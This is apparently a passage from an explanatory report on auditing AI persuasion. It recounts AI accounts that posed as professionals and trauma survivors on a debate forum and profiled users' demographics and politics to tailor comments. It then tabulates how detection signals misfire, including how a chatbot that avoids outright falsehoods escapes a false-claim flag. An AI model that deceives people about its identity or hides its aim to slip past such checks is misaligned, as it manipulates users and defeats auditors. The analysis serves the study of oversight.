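The moderators and users who objected did so because nobody had asked for their consent, the forum bans undisclosed bots, and the accounts had posed as professionals and as people with traumatic pasts. Other AI models had also guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the comments could be tailored to them. These objections would have applied even if no one had been persuaded. Users came to this forum to have their views challenged and publicly credited comments that changed their minds, so a change of mind was not in itself a harm to them.

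A limit on influence would therefore not have addressed the complaint. A ban on undisclosed AI accounts would have addressed part of it, and is easy to state because an account is either labelled as an AI or it isn't. But the ban would still allow a labelled chatbot with a hidden aim, and in the UK experiment the label didn't protect people.

### Honest persuasion flagged and manipulation missed

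Each sign makes both kinds of error, though not equally often.

| Sign | Honest persuasion it can flag | Manipulation it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative cues | A true warning that frightens people | Steering towards a hidden goal without obvious pressure |
| A very large change of mind | Successful debunking | Most promotion of conspiracy theories |
| False claims | An honest mistake | True facts chosen to mislead |
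| An effect that shrinks after a warning | Truthful corrections of economic beliefs | The promotion of random books |
| An undisclosed AI | An unlabelled helpline that gives correct answers | A labelled chatbot that hides its aim |
| Objections afterwards | Good advice that someone resents | Steering that people don't mind or never discover |

An auditor can reduce one type of error by changing the threshold for flagging, but this usually increases the other. As a rough example using false claims, suppose every conversation contains 12 checkable claims, about the number Costello and colleagues found, and the false ones are scattered at random. Their averages then give these error rates.

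| Rule for flagging a conversation | Debunking flagged | Promotion missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o, one false claim | 42% | 4% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, two false claims | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate, one false claim | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate, two false claims | 8% | 84% |

A rule that flags two false claims detects promotion fairly well when a model lies freely, but it misses five promotions in six once the model avoids outright falsehoods. But promotion without such falsehoods is much less effective, so a company that enforced accuracy would still have protected people from much of the promotion's influence.

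The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the conversation to a reviewer, flagging 42 per cent of honest debunkings wastes the reviewer's time. If a flag blocks the chatbot's reply, someone who believes a false theory misses the debunking because it contained a wrong date.
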